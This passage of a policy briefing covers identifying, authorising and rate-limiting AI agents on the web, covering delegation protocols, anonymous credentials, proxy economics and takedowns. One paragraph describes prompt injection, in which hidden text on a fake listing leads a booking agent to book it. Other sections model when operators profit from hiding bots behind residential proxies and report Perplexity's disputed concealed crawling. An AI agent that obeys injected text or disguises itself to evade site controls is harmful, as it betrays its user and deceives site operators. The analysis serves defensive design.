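Card networks are an obvious place to start because they already connect a shop, a customer and a bank that have never dealt with one another. Lohe and Allen's *Securing agentic commerce* describes how Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay build on Web Bot Auth. An agent's developer registers with the card network, which publishes the agent's public key in its own directory. The agent signs its requests to shops, and the signature includes a tag that shows whether the agent is browsing or paying.

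A company that filters the shop's traffic can do the checking. Besides verifying the signature, Cloudflare checks the tag. It also keeps a record of recent nonces for these protocols, which it doesn't do for ordinary Web Bot Auth, so it can reject a copied request. (The sample browsing request that Lohe and Allen print carries the general Web Bot Auth tag, and would fail the tag check they describe below it.)

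Registration also stops an operator from escaping a bad reputation just by buying another domain, because it would have to register with Visa again. The card network can link the transaction to a cardholder, which gives the shop a connection to a person. The drawback is that registration adds another gatekeeper, since an agent can't join just by publishing a key.

Lohe and Allen begin with questions a shop might ask: whether the agent is approved, whether it represents a known customer, and whether that customer gave it instructions the shop should respect. As they describe them, the protocols address approval and the customer's identity but cover instructions much less. None of Cloudflare's checks compares the purchase with what the cardholder asked for, and the signature in the sample request covers only the shop's name and the page. Resolving a dispute about a £420 room would require a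 record of the £300 limit and a signature that covers the price.

The FIDO Alliance is an industry group that develops login standards. Its head, Andrew Shikiar, argues in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that purchases by agents need human authorisation and limits that others can verify cryptographically.

### How OAuth compares

Many sites already let software act for a customer through a standard called OAuth. For instance, someone can use it to connect an outside app to her GitHub account without giving the app her password. She logs in at GitHub, sees the permissions the app wants, and approves them. GitHub then issues the app a token, which the app presents with each request.

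If the hotel used OAuth, it wouldn't need a signature from the woman, because she would give her consent on the hotel's own page. The hotel would know which account had approved AgentCo, and she could cancel the token without changing her password. But she would need an account first, and the hotel would have to build an OAuth service that agents could use. OAuth permissions are also usually broad, and a typical one, "make bookings", places no limit on the price. An extension, RFC 9396, lets an app request permission for something as specific as one payment of a stated amount, but both sides have to support it.

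| How the agent gets in | What it presents | What the hotel can establish | How she stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her password | Her login, then a cookie | The account | Changes the password and ends open sessions |
| OAuth | A token from the hotel | The account, the app she approved and its permissions | Cancels the token |
| Card network | A registered agent's signature and payment details | A registered agent and a link to a cardholder | Asks AgentCo or her bank |
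| Signed grant | Her signed limits and AgentCo's signature | The agent, the limits and control of her key | Cancels the grant, if the hotel checks for that |

Standards writers haven't settled on one design. Flanagan (2026) reviews the competing proposals in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*, two of which are called AAuth. Dick Hardt's AAuth now contributes to work at the OpenID Foundation, while Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White's AAuth would extend OAuth. An IETF group on the identity of software workloads is developing a third proposal, AIMS. Flanagan predicted, partly as a joke, that another dozen drafts would appear soon.

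### Three research proposals, and what came of them

Researchers had asked for much of this before the companies began building it. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan and colleagues proposed giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. Anyone dealing with that instance could look up information about it, including whom to contact if it malfunctioned. They thought the case for identifiers was strongest where a system could do a lot of damage, for example by moving money.

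In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), South and colleagues proposed adding three tokens to OAuth and OpenID Connect, a login standard built on it. One identifies the user, one identifies the agent, and a delegation token links the two and states what the agent may do. They also proposed a way to translate permissions written in ordinary language into rules that software can enforce and an auditor can read, which addresses the problem Loosemore raises.

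*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) includes identifiers in a set of shared systems. Some of these systems would bind an agent's actions to a legally responsible person or company. Others would let people report incidents or undo what an agent has done.

Companies have built ways to identify an agent's operator and, for card payments, to link the agent to the customer. There has been less progress on identifying single instances of an agent. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that two IETF groups met jointly in November and discussed how loosely OAuth has treated the difference between a piece of software and one running copy of it. The difference matters when an agent creates a subagent to do part of a job, because the site then has to decide which of them it needs to know about. The same IETF meeting included a session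 on delegation and on tracing agents' interactions, which suggests that the record-keeping South and colleagues wanted is still at an early stage. To undo an agent's actions, shops mostly rely on the cancellations and refunds they already had.

### What a trail of grants reveals

Flanagan's main worry is privacy. An agent's requests can reveal more than ordinary browsing does, because they may include the user's purpose and constraints. For example, a traveller might ask her agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition, costs less than a certain amount and gets her to a job interview without her employer finding out. A few visits to airline websites would reveal little of this. No company in the transaction needs all of this information, but if each receives a persistent identifier for the user, they could combine what they have.

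Flanagan points out that a site can establish that an agent has authority without knowing who gave it, so this isn't an argument against delegation itself. The woman's phone could use a separate key for each site, so the hotel and the airline would have no common key to match. Some cryptographic tokens go further and prevent even a single site from linking two of her visits.

Card networks are a harder case. They already see what people buy, but Lohe and Allen describe a signature that shows an agent is allowed to browse a shop on behalf of a specific Visa cardholder. People don't normally show a card just to browse. If shops came to expect this signature from agents before showing a price, they could treat known customers differently, and Consumer Reports' anonymous shopper would have even more trouble.

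### When every check passes

A delegation scheme can work as designed and still produce a bad result, most simply when a thief logs in as the customer. Lee cites an earlier Cloudflare finding that 41% of logins across its network used leaked credentials. That figure includes people who never changed an exposed password, so not all of those logins were thefts, but it shows that a correct password is weak evidence of who is logging in. If the thief can also get a new phone accepted on the account, he can sign grants too, and the hotel's records will show the customer as having approved everything.

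An attacker can also leave the credentials alone and take over the agent. Language models read web pages, and somebody can plant text on a page that the model treats as an instruction, a technique called prompt injection. Suppose a fraudster lists a nonexistent flat in Lisbon for £299, with hidden text telling agents to choose it, and the agent books it. AgentCo's signature is genuine, the woman did sign the grant, and the price is under £300. The grant still keeps her from losing more than £300. Reyzelman's complaint that identity doesn't show a site whether to let a visitor in is weaker against a grant, which records what the person allowed, but the site can't tell from the grant whether the agent was still working for her.

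Some agents, such as a local agent in the woman's browser, present nothing. The hotel doesn't know that an agent is there, so it has no reason to ask for a grant.

### Limiting the action instead

Loosemore would address this last problem by limiting the action itself, whoever seems to be performing it. The limits include a spending cap, another check with the customer before anything unusual or irreversible, a receipt, and a way to undo the result.

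The hotel could let any logged-in visitor book a refundable room for up to £300. For a non-refundable booking or a change of email address, it could ask the woman to confirm on her phone. It would send her the receipt and hold the room for an hour before charging a cancellation fee. The hotel wouldn't need to detect an agent to do any of this, and these steps would also protect her against a thief or a careless click.

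An emailed confirmation link is of little use if her agent can read her email, since the agent could click it. A fingerprint check on a separate device is much better, but if the hotel asks for one at every step, she will probably start approving requests without reading them.

Caps can also fail. If the hotel limits each booking to £300 but not the number of bookings, a hijacked agent can make ten and spend £3,000. A cap on the daily total prevents this at one site, but the agent could go to ten hotels and stay within the cap at each. Only whoever controls the money can enforce a limit across all of them. *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access* (Manic, 2026) describes wallets with an overall allowance, a maximum size for each transaction and a list of approved recipients, though agents couldn't yet spend from them in August 2026. With a £300 allowance, the agent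 could spend no more than £300 across all ten hotels.

Loosemore doubts that methods from payments will transfer neatly to benefits, health or housing. A clinic can't recall a medical record that an agent has sent to the wrong place, the way a shop can refund a booking. Limits on single actions also don't help when the problem is the number of actions. The briefing mentions a Dutch municipality where objections to property-tax valuations rose by 400% after a company launched an AI service to file them. People using AI filed those objections, not agents acting alone, and each taxpayer was entitled to object, so a perfect record of who had authorised each one wouldn't have reduced the number.

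These limits don't cover reading, which is their largest gap. Looking at a price spends no money and changes no account, so the woman has nothing to confirm and the hotel has nothing to reverse. A scraper can copy every page on the hotel's site without reaching a step where the limits apply.

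## Can a site limit an agent without learning who is behind it?

A scraper that copies every page does harm through the number of pages it opens, so the hotel site needs to count its visits but doesn't need to know who runs it. The site would let the woman in Leeds send an agent to open 100 pages a day if it could be sure that nobody else was opening 100,000. But a scraper can get around a limit on each IP address by renting more addresses, and a limit on each account would make her log in just to look at prices.

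In April 2026, Cloudflare described a "rate limit trilemma", in which a system for controlling access can be at most two of decentralised, anonymous and accountable. Roughly, decentralised means that no single body decides who takes part, anonymous means that a site can't identify visitors, and accountable means that a visitor who misbehaves can't escape the consequences by starting afresh.

### Theorem or rule of thumb?

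The ordinary web is decentralised and anonymous, so anyone can visit a site, and a blocked scraper can return through another exit node with a clean record.

Cloudflare gives logging in through another company as an example of a system that is both decentralised and accountable. The site can close a visitor's account, but the visitor has to register, and the login company learns which sites they visit. Web Bot Auth is arguably more decentralised, since anyone can publish a key, but less accountable, since a blocked operator can buy a new domain and publish another key there.

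Cloudflare admits that no widely deployed system provides the remaining pair, anonymity and accountability, for the same party. The closest precedent it offers is the certificate system behind HTTPS, whose rules hold websites to account, but a website with a certificate isn't anonymous. A quota of anonymous tokens from a single issuer would be a better example.

The trilemma is a rule of thumb. Cloudflare does not prove it and goes on to argue for building a system with all three properties. John Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) proves a related theorem, that one participant can practically always pose as many unless a central authority vouches for identities. A limit per visitor therefore needs somebody to vouch for visitors.

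More than one body can issue these credentials, though accountability weakens gradually as the number of issuers grows. If the hotel site accepts credentials from ten issuers, and each gives a person one credential good for 100 visits a day, someone who goes to all ten is limited to 1,000 visits a day instead of 100.

"Accountable" also has two meanings here. It can mean that a visitor can't exceed a quota, or that they can be held responsible later for what they did. Anonymous credentials can enforce a quota, but sites that use them lose most of their ability to hold visitors responsible later. Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge that their version for bots can't support block lists of individual bots or audits of a bot's behaviour.

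### How an issuer signs a token it can't see

Privacy Pass, an IETF standard, lets an issuer hand out tokens that it can't recognise when somebody redeems them. One way to do this is with a blind signature. In an example with toy numbers, the issuer's public key is the pair 55 and 3, its private key is 27, and every result is the remainder after dividing by 55.

1. The agent picks a random number as its token, say 7, and another, say 3, to disguise it. It computes 7 × 3³ = 189, which leaves 24, and sends 24 to the issuer.
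2. The issuer raises 24 to the power 27, which leaves 29, and sends that back.
3. The agent removes the disguise by dividing by 3. In this arithmetic the answer is 28, because 28 × 3 = 84, which leaves 29. The number 28 is the issuer's signature on 7.
4. The agent shows the site 7 and 28. The site checks that 28³ leaves 7, and that nobody has already spent 7.

The issuer saw 24 and 29, and the site saw 7 and 28. They can't match the two pairs even if they compare records, because 24 could equally well have come from any other token. For example, the token 8 disguised with 42 also gives 24. Real systems use numbers of more than 600 digits. The random number in the token is called a nullifier, because a site cancels the token by recording that number.

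This works as a rate limit only if somebody restricts how many tokens each person gets. Cloudflare suggests that AI platforms do it. A user would log in to the platform, which would let her collect perhaps 100 tokens an hour from the issuer. If a platform let users collect too many tokens, the issuer could stop trusting it.

Nobody can revoke unspent Privacy Pass tokens, so an attacker who starts with 100 and is caught on the fifth request still has 95. An agent also can't safely show one token at two sites, because the sites could compare nullifiers and learn that they had the same visitor.

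### One credential for many visits

Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC) replace the pile of tokens with one credential, which the holder can present a fixed number of times. The credential contains a secret that the issuer has certified without seeing it. For each visit, the agent computes a tag:

tag = F(secret, site and date, i)

Here i is a number from 1 to 100, and F is a function whose results look random to anyone without the secret. The agent sends the tag with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the site that the agent computed the tag correctly but doesn't reveal the secret. The agent can make only 100 different tags for each site and date, and the site refuses any it has already seen. The tags differ between sites, so sites can't compare them.

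*Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography* (Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez, 2026) specified the method, called ARC, but the IETF's Privacy Pass working group abandoned it on 22 July 2026. According to the record for a companion draft, *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (Faz Hernandez, Yun and Wood, 2026), the group couldn't develop an attractive version with "post-quantum unlinkability". A site could save ARC presentations now and link them once it had a powerful enough quantum computer, and no later upgrade would protect visits it had already recorded. Both drafts expired in September.

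*Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger and Katz, 2026) describes a credential that works like a prepaid card with a hidden balance. To spend from it, the holder proves that the balance is large enough and gives up the credential. The issuer then returns a new one for the remainder, without learning how much is left.

This gives a site more control than ARC does. The site can deduct more credits for suspicious requests, or cut a visitor off by not returning a new credential. But it has to do either at the time of the request. If the hotel discovers fraud the next day, it can't work out which credential the culprit now holds. An agent also has to wait for each new credential before making its next request, so someone running five agents in parallel would need five credentials.

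Schlesinger and Katz write that a quantum computer couldn't link a user's past visits but could break the system's security, so an attacker might forge credits. A site could fix that by switching systems when such computers arrive. The February 2026 version was an individual draft due to expire in August, but newer proposals build on it. In November, Cloudflare's *The post-quantum future of web privacy* (2026) also discussed the quantum threat to such protocols.

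### What the cryptography costs

Cloudflare measured these methods in October 2025. Its figures give the following totals for 1,000 visits, including issuing the tokens or credentials:

| Method | Server computing time | Data sent |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy Pass with blind signatures | 2.7 seconds | 812 KB |
| Privacy Pass with VOPRF | 0.16 seconds | 160 KB |
| ARC | 0.74 seconds | 289 KB |
| ACT | 1.8 seconds | 2,008 KB |

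VOPRF is a faster way to make Privacy Pass tokens than blind signatures, but whoever checks a token needs the issuer's private key. The same is true of ARC and ACT, which are anonymous credentials. Cloudflare concludes that single-use tokens take less server time than anonymous credentials. By Cloudflare's own figures, that is true of VOPRF, but blind signatures take more server time than either ARC or ACT.

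ACT adds about 2 KB to each visit, compared with 18 KB for the hotel's search page. A site that received 1,000 such visits a second would need about two processor cores to check them. In Schlesinger and Katz's draft, the proof is 32 × (14 + 4L) bytes, where L is the number of binary digits in the largest allowed balance. That is 1,344 bytes for a maximum balance of 100 and 3,008 bytes for a maximum of a million.

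This overhead wouldn't stop a large site. Cloudflare already handles billions of Privacy Pass tokens a day, mainly for privacy relay services, which hide their users' addresses. Work on tokens for agents is at a much earlier stage. In a 2025 demonstration of ACT, Cloudflare gave an agent three credits to spend on fetching a pizzeria's menu. According to Schlesinger's slides, *Anonymous Credit Tokens*, from an IETF meeting that November, Cloudflare and Google were "exploring deployment" to limit AI agents.

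### A hundred visits a day

Suppose each AgentCo customer gets 100 visits a day to the hotel site under ACT. AgentCo vouches for the customers, and the company that filters the hotel's traffic issues and checks the credentials.

1. In the morning, the woman's agent asks for a credential. AgentCo sees that she hasn't had one today and tells the issuer that it vouches for one customer, without saying which.
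2. The agent picks a random nullifier and sends it in disguise. The issuer returns a credential worth 100 credits, labelled with the hotel's name and the date.
3. To open a page, the agent reveals the nullifier and proves that it has at least one credit. It also sends a new nullifier in disguise.
4. The issuer records the old nullifier as spent, passes the request to the hotel and returns a credential worth 99.

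After 100 pages, the agent's balance is zero. To open another, it would have to prove that the balance after the deduction isn't negative. It would do this by showing that the remainder fits in a fixed number of binary digits (here seven, which cover 0 to 127) without revealing the digits. Zero minus one doesn't fit, because the arithmetic wraps round to a number with 253 binary digits, so the agent can't produce a valid proof.

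The agent could try an earlier credential that still had credits, but the issuer has recorded its nullifier. It could ask for a new credential, but AgentCo knows the woman has already received today's.

| Who | What it sees | What the credential hides from it |
|---|---|---|
| AgentCo | She collected a credential today | Where she spends it |
| Issuer | AgentCo vouched for someone, and later someone spent a credit | Which customer it was, and whether two visits came from the same one |
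| Hotel site | A request that passed the check | The same, plus her balance |

AgentCo's row is for an agent that runs on her laptop. If the agent runs in AgentCo's cloud, AgentCo sees every page anyway, because its own servers open the pages.

The hotel may still recognise her from her IP address, cookies or timing. An anonymous credential therefore gives the most privacy when something also hides her address, but hiding addresses is what makes residential proxies so troublesome. The issuer could also make customers traceable by putting a different label on each one's credential. The label is visible at every visit and carries over to each new credential, so her software needs to check that every customer has the same one.

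An address pool doesn't enlarge this quota. The credential holds the balance, so an agent that sends 100 requests through 100 exit nodes has still used it up. To copy a million pages in a day, the scraper needs 10,000 credentials instead of 695 addresses, and each credential must come from an account that AgentCo believes belongs to a different person.

But this works only if the hotel treats visitors without credentials worse. If those visitors still get 60 pages an hour per address, the scraper will ignore the credentials and rent the 695 addresses.

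### Who may vouch for a visitor?

Once sites treat visitors better for holding credentials, whoever issues those credentials has power over who can use the web comfortably. One way to reduce that power is to have many issuers.

Cloudflare, Mozilla, Google and Microsoft are developing a protocol called PACT to verify legitimate traffic without tracking users, according to Constantin (2026) in *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge*. TechSpot's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Edge, and Firefox to tackle bot traffic* (2026) also lists Shopify and reports that the group plans to submit PACT for standardisation. Schlesinger (2026) reports that participants at a London workshop in May decided that PACT also covered AI agents in browsers.

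The workshop led to MoLE, a design that separates vouching for visitors from limiting them (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026, *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture*). An "anchor" is a company or site that already knows the visitor, perhaps because she has an account or has paid for something. It gives her an endorsement, which she exchanges for a credential at a "moderator", the party that controls access to the hotel site. She proves that the endorsement came from an anchor the moderator accepts, without revealing which one.

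In MoLE, an agent can present its user's credential, and the site can't tell from the credential whether the agent or the user is visiting. If the agent misbehaves, the user loses access. This gives the user a reason to choose a careful agent, but losing access would be harsh if a malicious page had hijacked the agent.

Hiding the anchor prevents a site from favouring, say, a bank's customers over a library's. It also protects a careless anchor. If one of ten anchors endorses anyone who asks, the hotel will see more abuse but won't know which anchor to drop. It could test them by dropping one at a time, but each trial would shut out honest people endorsed by that anchor. Schlesinger and colleagues intend to give moderators a way to measure the abuse linked to each anchor, but that section of their July draft is only a placeholder.

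Under the draft's formula for duplicates, someone who holds E endorsements and can make X requests before losing each credential gets X × E requests in total. At 100 requests per credential, 1,000 people with ten endorsements each could supply enough requests for the scraper's million pages. A thief with an anchor's private key could create unlimited endorsements.

*MoLE Protocols* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026) describes a scheme that prevents anyone from redeeming the same endorsement twice with one moderator in a given period. The scheme can't prevent people from lending or selling endorsements. Rescorla and Barnes point out that two bots interested in different sites can pool their allowances. A scraper could also pay people for their allowances, as proxy companies already pay people for bandwidth.

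MoLE is still an early proposal, and some of its methods may disappear, according to the protocols draft. The IETF has set up a mailing list for it that is not part of any working group.

### One credential per person

Another way to stop duplicates is to give each person only one credential. *Personhood Credentials* (2024), by Adler and colleagues, proposes that an issuer such as a government check that someone is a real person who doesn't already have a credential from it. The holder would then use a different pseudonym at each site. Sites couldn't link the pseudonyms to each other, and the issuer couldn't track the holder across sites.

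The pseudonym stays the same at any one site, so the hotel could ban a fraudster a week later, which isn't possible with ACT. The drawback is that the hotel can link all her visits. Adler and colleagues also suggest that people could use the credentials to show that an AI agent acts for a real person. They accept that someone might get credentials from several issuers, so the scheme limits duplicates without eliminating them. It also doesn't stop people from renting out their credentials.

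Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, criticised digital ID systems that allow each person only one identity in *Does digital ID have risks even if it's ZK-wrapped?* (2025). People often protect their privacy by keeping several accounts, which a limit of one per person would prevent. Someone with power over an ID holder could also force her to reveal the secret behind all her pseudonyms. Buterin prefers many kinds of ID issuer, with none dominant, but this would again let one person obtain several identities.

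Chris Gilliard, a privacy researcher, objected that such schemes rely on the public to adapt to problems that AI companies created. Cloudflare's observation that there are "wanted bots" and "unwanted humans" also counts against the idea, because a personhood credential wouldn't show the hotel which of the two it had. An archive's crawler couldn't qualify for a credential at all, because it doesn't act for any one person.

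Some people will always be refused access, either by mistake or because they lack the right documents or phone. Cloudflare warns that a system that first asks visitors to prove they solved a puzzle could later demand proof of an approved device or a Google account. It proposes testing whether people anywhere can build their own device and browser and still get access to the web. If approval by particular manufacturers becomes the only workable signal, Cloudflare says, "we should stop".

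Schlesinger and colleagues propose a modest safeguard. When a site requests a credential but doesn't require one, browsers and agents that have one should sometimes withhold it at random. A site that broke for people without credentials would then occasionally break for everyone else too, and its owner would notice. This doesn't help people without credentials at sites that require them. If the hotel leaves an allowance for visitors without credentials, the scraper with 695 addresses can claim it too.

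## What does hiding cost, and when does it pay?

Renting 695 home addresses need not cost a scraper more than renting one, because residential proxy companies usually charge for data, not addresses. In October 2026, Oxylabs advertised its network "from just $4 per GB". A "from" price is normally for customers who commit to a large volume, so a small customer would probably pay more. Claims Journal's *FBI Probes Whether Alarum Unit Is Behind Co-Opted Home Devices* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report, also puts the cheapest access at a few dollars a gigabyte.

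A gigabyte is enough for 500 pages of 2 megabytes, so at $4 each of those pages costs 0.8 cents:

| What the program sends or fetches | Data | Cost of one | Cost of a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A login attempt | 5 KB | 0.002 cents | $20 |
| The hotel's search page, text only | 18 KB | 0.007 cents | $72 |
| A page with a few scripts | 100 KB | 0.04 cents | $400 |
| A page with all its pictures | 2 MB | 0.8 cents | $8,000 |

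A scraper that collects only prices can skip the images and pay about a hundredth as much. An agent that works from screenshots can't do this so easily, because it needs the page to look right.

Some customers have paid less than these figures suggest. Dubois, in *Google Disrupts 10+ IPIDEA-Related Chinese Proxy Providers*, says that more than 20 sellers based in Hong Kong entered the market between 2022 and 2024, undercut the older companies and popularised plans with unlimited data for a fixed fee. On such a plan, loading another page costs nothing extra until the customer's connection is full.

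Revenue has still grown. Craig Labovitz of Nokia Deepfield, which sells network security, told Bloomberg that the market had gone from tens of millions of dollars to billions, "largely" because of AI companies. Analysts' estimates of annual sales range from $100 million to $3 billion, so no single estimate is reliable. If prices did fall while revenue rose, the amount of data sold must have grown faster than revenue.

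Besides data, an operator pays for browsers, captcha solving and failed attempts. Suppose, with invented prices, that a browser costs 10 cents an hour to run and opens 400 pages an hour, which adds 0.025 cents a page. One page in ten shows a captcha, and a solving service charges 0.2 cents for each, which adds another 0.02 cents a page on average. One attempt in ten fails and costs as much as a success. A 2 MB page then costs about 0.94 cents, compared with 0.8 for data alone, and a 100 KB page costs about 0.09 cents, compared with 0.04. So for light pages, getting past a site's other defences can cost more than the residential proxy does. An operator that identified itself might need the browser too, so only part of this is the cost of hiding.

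### A rule for when to hide

The following rule is an illustration, and it leaves out a good deal. An operator that cares only about money should hide when

value × (chance if hidden − chance if open) > proxy cost + expected penalty

All terms are per page. "Chance" means the chance of getting the page. The expected penalty is the chance of being caught times the loss if caught, divided by the number of pages.

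Suppose a page is worth 2 cents to the operator, and the site admits the operator's bot 40% of the time when it identifies itself and 90% of the time when it hides. Hiding raises the chance of getting the page by 50 percentage points, which is worth 1 cent. If the page is 2 MB, the proxy costs 0.8 cents, so the operator gains 0.2 cents per page, or $2,000 over a million pages. A 1% chance of losing $200,000 would cancel that gain. If the page is 100 KB, the proxy costs only 0.04 cents, so the operator gains $9,600 over a million pages, and it would take a 1% chance of losing $960,000 to cancel the gain.

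A site can't do much about the proxy's price, but it can admit more of the agents that sign their requests. This table shows what hiding gains or loses, in cents per page, as the site's welcome and the expected penalty change:

| Page | Signed agents admitted | No penalty | Penalty of 0.2 cents | Penalty of 1 cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 MB | 40% | 0.20 | 0 | −0.80 |
| 2 MB | 60% | −0.20 | −0.40 | −1.20 |
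| 2 MB | 80% | −0.60 | −0.80 | −1.60 |
| 100 KB | 40% | 0.96 | 0.76 | −0.04 |
| 100 KB | 60% | 0.56 | 0.36 | −0.44 |
| 100 KB | 80% | 0.16 | −0.04 | −0.84 |

With no penalty, hiding is no longer worthwhile for the heavy page once the site admits half of the signed requests, or for the light page once it admits 88%.

A well-known agent is probably closer to the 80% rows than the 40% rows. When Chen and colleagues labelled their requests as ChatGPT-User, about 79% of the sites that served Chrome still answered, and the real ChatGPT-User may do better. A small, little-known operator might do much worse.

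The 2 cents for the value of a page is the invented figure that matters most. A page showing that seats have just come on sale might be worth 20 cents or $20 to a ticket reseller, and at those values the proxy's price hardly affects the decision.

### Signing first and hiding later

The table covers only operators that sign everything or hide everything. An operator can do better by requesting access openly first and hiding only when the site refuses. Cloudflare accused Perplexity of something like this, and Perplexity disputed most of the accusation.

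Take a site that admits 80 of every 100 signed requests. The operator sends the 20 refused requests again through a residential proxy and gets 10 more pages. If the site finds out and cuts the operator's welcome to 40, the operator can still send the other 60 through the proxy and end up with 90 pages. What it earns per 100 pages, after paying for the proxy, is:

| What the operator does | 2 MB pages | 100 KB pages |
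|---|---|---|
| Signs, and accepts the refusals | $1.60 | $1.60 |
| Signs, then hides for the 20 refused | $1.64 | $1.79 |
| Gets caught, then hides for the 60 refused | $1.32 | $1.78 |

The threat of a worse welcome deters cheating fairly well when pages are heavy. The operator gains 4 cents by cheating and loses 32 cents from its new income if caught, so cheating is unprofitable once the chance of being caught exceeds one in eight. The threat doesn't work for light pages, because the proxy gives the operator nearly everything the welcome did. Even an operator certain to be caught does better by cheating than by accepting the refusals.

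A site that wants to reward agents for identifying themselves has to offer something they can't get while hiding behind a residential proxy. A logged-in session, a completed payment or a contract might work, but a higher rate limit on public pages won't.

### Four kinds of operator

For a large AI company, the penalty is the largest term in the calculation. Suppose it wants a billion light pages and sites admit 80% of its signed requests. By the figures above, hiding to get the other 20% would gain it about $1.9 million. A company with billions in revenue has little reason to risk a lawsuit for that, or to risk having a filtering company drop its declared bots, as Cloudflare dropped Perplexity's. The calculation would change for pages that nobody else has, such as a large video archive, and the company can also buy those from someone else who hides. Labovitz's remark about AI companies is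 consistent with either arrangement. Even if a company publicly promises to sign every request, a site can't tell from that what the company buys from contractors.

A scraping firm sells its ability to hide. Sites rarely want its visits, so its chance of getting a page openly may be close to zero, and in that case the rule favours hiding by a wide margin. If the page is still worth 2 cents and hiding works 90% of the time, the firm gains 1.8 cents on average and spends 0.8 cents or less. Signing its requests would only make them easier to refuse. The firm might stop hiding if sites sold it the same pages for less than the cost of getting past their defences.

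A shopping agent with a payment card is in nearly the opposite position. Suppose it opens 30 heavy pages to book a hotel room, which costs only 24 cents in proxy fees, and earns a $15 commission. If the site admits signed agents 85% of the time and hidden ones 90%, hiding adds an average of 75 cents per attempt, or 51 cents after the proxy fees. But the agent has to give a name and a card to book, and fraud filters look for signs such as a Leeds card used through a proxy on a television in Manchester with a brand-new cookie. If hiding makes the hotel reject 3.8% more of the payments, that gain disappears. The agent's operator also wants repeat business, which a rejected payment could put at risk.

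A criminal who tests stolen passwords has no access to lose by hiding, because no site would knowingly let them in. A million attempts use 5 GB and cost $20. If one in 10,000 works and each account sells for $1 (invented figures again), the attempts bring in $100. Proxies would have to become five times as expensive before the business stopped making a profit. Prison is a severe penalty, but a small chance of it, spread over hundreds of millions of attempts, may not do much to deter someone in a country that won't extradite.

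Signing can therefore change whether the shopping agent hides, and probably whether the large AI company hides the traffic it sends itself. It can also change the choice of smaller operators that would benefit from a good reputation, like the price-comparison bot that needs 50 searches an hour. It can't do much by itself to stop the scraping firm from hiding, and it can't stop the criminal at all.

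### Selling the page instead

A site could stop refusing the bot and charge it for each page. Cloudflare began a private test of such charges in July 2025.

The rule also gives the most that a site could charge. Suppose payment guarantees the page. An operator that hides pays for the proxy, risks the penalty and still misses one page in ten. Paying is better when

price < value × (1 − chance if hidden) + proxy cost + expected penalty

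For the 2-cent page with no penalty, that comes to 1 cent if the page is 2 MB and 0.24 cents if it is 100 KB. The site could therefore get up to $10 for a thousand 2 MB pages but only $2.40 for a thousand 100 KB pages. An expected penalty of 0.2 cents per page would raise the $2.40 to $4.40.

Cheap proxies therefore limit what publishers can charge, even when operators would rather pay. Publishers that sell text may have the most to lose, because text files are small and cost little to fetch through a proxy. Operators also won't pay much for access they usually get free. If a site admits 80% of signed requests without charge, guaranteed admission is worth at most 0.4 cents. To charge more, the site would have to refuse more of the bots that identify themselves, which would give operators more reason to hide.

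Paying has another drawback for some buyers, since it leaves a record of who wanted the page. Consumer Reports could afford a fraction of a cent to check a price, but its bot would no longer be anonymous.

### Have takedowns made hiding dearer?

If takedowns made proxies expensive enough, more operators would find hiding not worth the money. In the first example above, where the site admits 40% of open requests, the proxy's price would have to rise from $4 a gigabyte to more than $5 to deter an operator from hiding when it fetches heavy pages. For 100 KB pages, it would have to rise above $100, an increase that a takedown seems unlikely to cause.

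The first big takedown of 2026 came on 28 January, when Google used legal action to shut down the domains that sold IPIDEA's service and those that controlled its devices. Google also had Play Protect, Android's built-in security software, remove apps that contained IPIDEA's kits. According to Dubois, The Wall Street Journal reported that IPIDEA would lose more than nine million devices. GreyNoise puts the loss at about 40% of IPIDEA's capacity, according to Help Net Security.

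GreyNoise also found that sessions with fingerprints linked to IPIDEA fell by 46% between December and February. Sessions from hosting companies rose over the same months, which GreyNoise thinks is consistent with operators replacing lost home connections with servers in data centres. This would help websites, because they can recognise data centre addresses. But GreyNoise's sensors attract scans and attacks, so the fall is weak evidence about scrapers, and some of it may have happened before Google acted.

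The recovery came partly from IPIDEA's competitors. "The infrastructure stayed," according to IPinfo, which found that IPIDEA's addresses overlapped heavily with those of rival providers in every period it examined from the third quarter of 2025 onwards. Ten affiliated brands each shared more than 79% of their addresses with IPIDEA. A customer whose supplier vanished in January could often have rented the same home IP addresses from another company the next day.

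Many customers seem to have gone to NetNut. Ben Brundage of Synthient told Krebs on Security (2026) that NetNut became much more popular after the IPIDEA takedown, and that it matched IPIDEA in traffic, quality and price per gigabyte. NetNut's parent company, Alarum Technologies, reported revenue of $11.7 million for the first quarter of 2026, 64% more than a year earlier. IPIDEA was in trouble for two of those three months. The increase is consistent with Brundage's account but doesn't prove it, because Alarum credited strong demand for its proxies and sales of new products, and some of that demand could have come from AI companies.

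### The seizure of NetNut

On 2 July 2026, the FBI and the criminal investigators of the US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), put a seizure notice on NetNut's home page after taking hundreds of domains. The Justice Department's statement, quoted in Claims Journal, describes an operation against NetNut's platforms, "its administrators and its users". Users were therefore among the stated targets, although seizing a domain doesn't in itself give investigators a list of customers.

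Google acted on the same day. Google Threat Intelligence Group put NetNut's network at 2 million devices or more and said the joint action had reduced it "by millions". If both statements are right and the true size wasn't far above the minimum, NetNut lost most of its network. Qurium, a non-profit that protects the websites of journalists and human rights groups, had been investigating NetNut after scrapers attacked sites it hosts. In *#Op NutCracker*, Qurium describes a sharp drop in NetNut's active traffic as one control domain after another went down. It reported the next day that major parts of the infrastructure were still running, mainly in European data centres.

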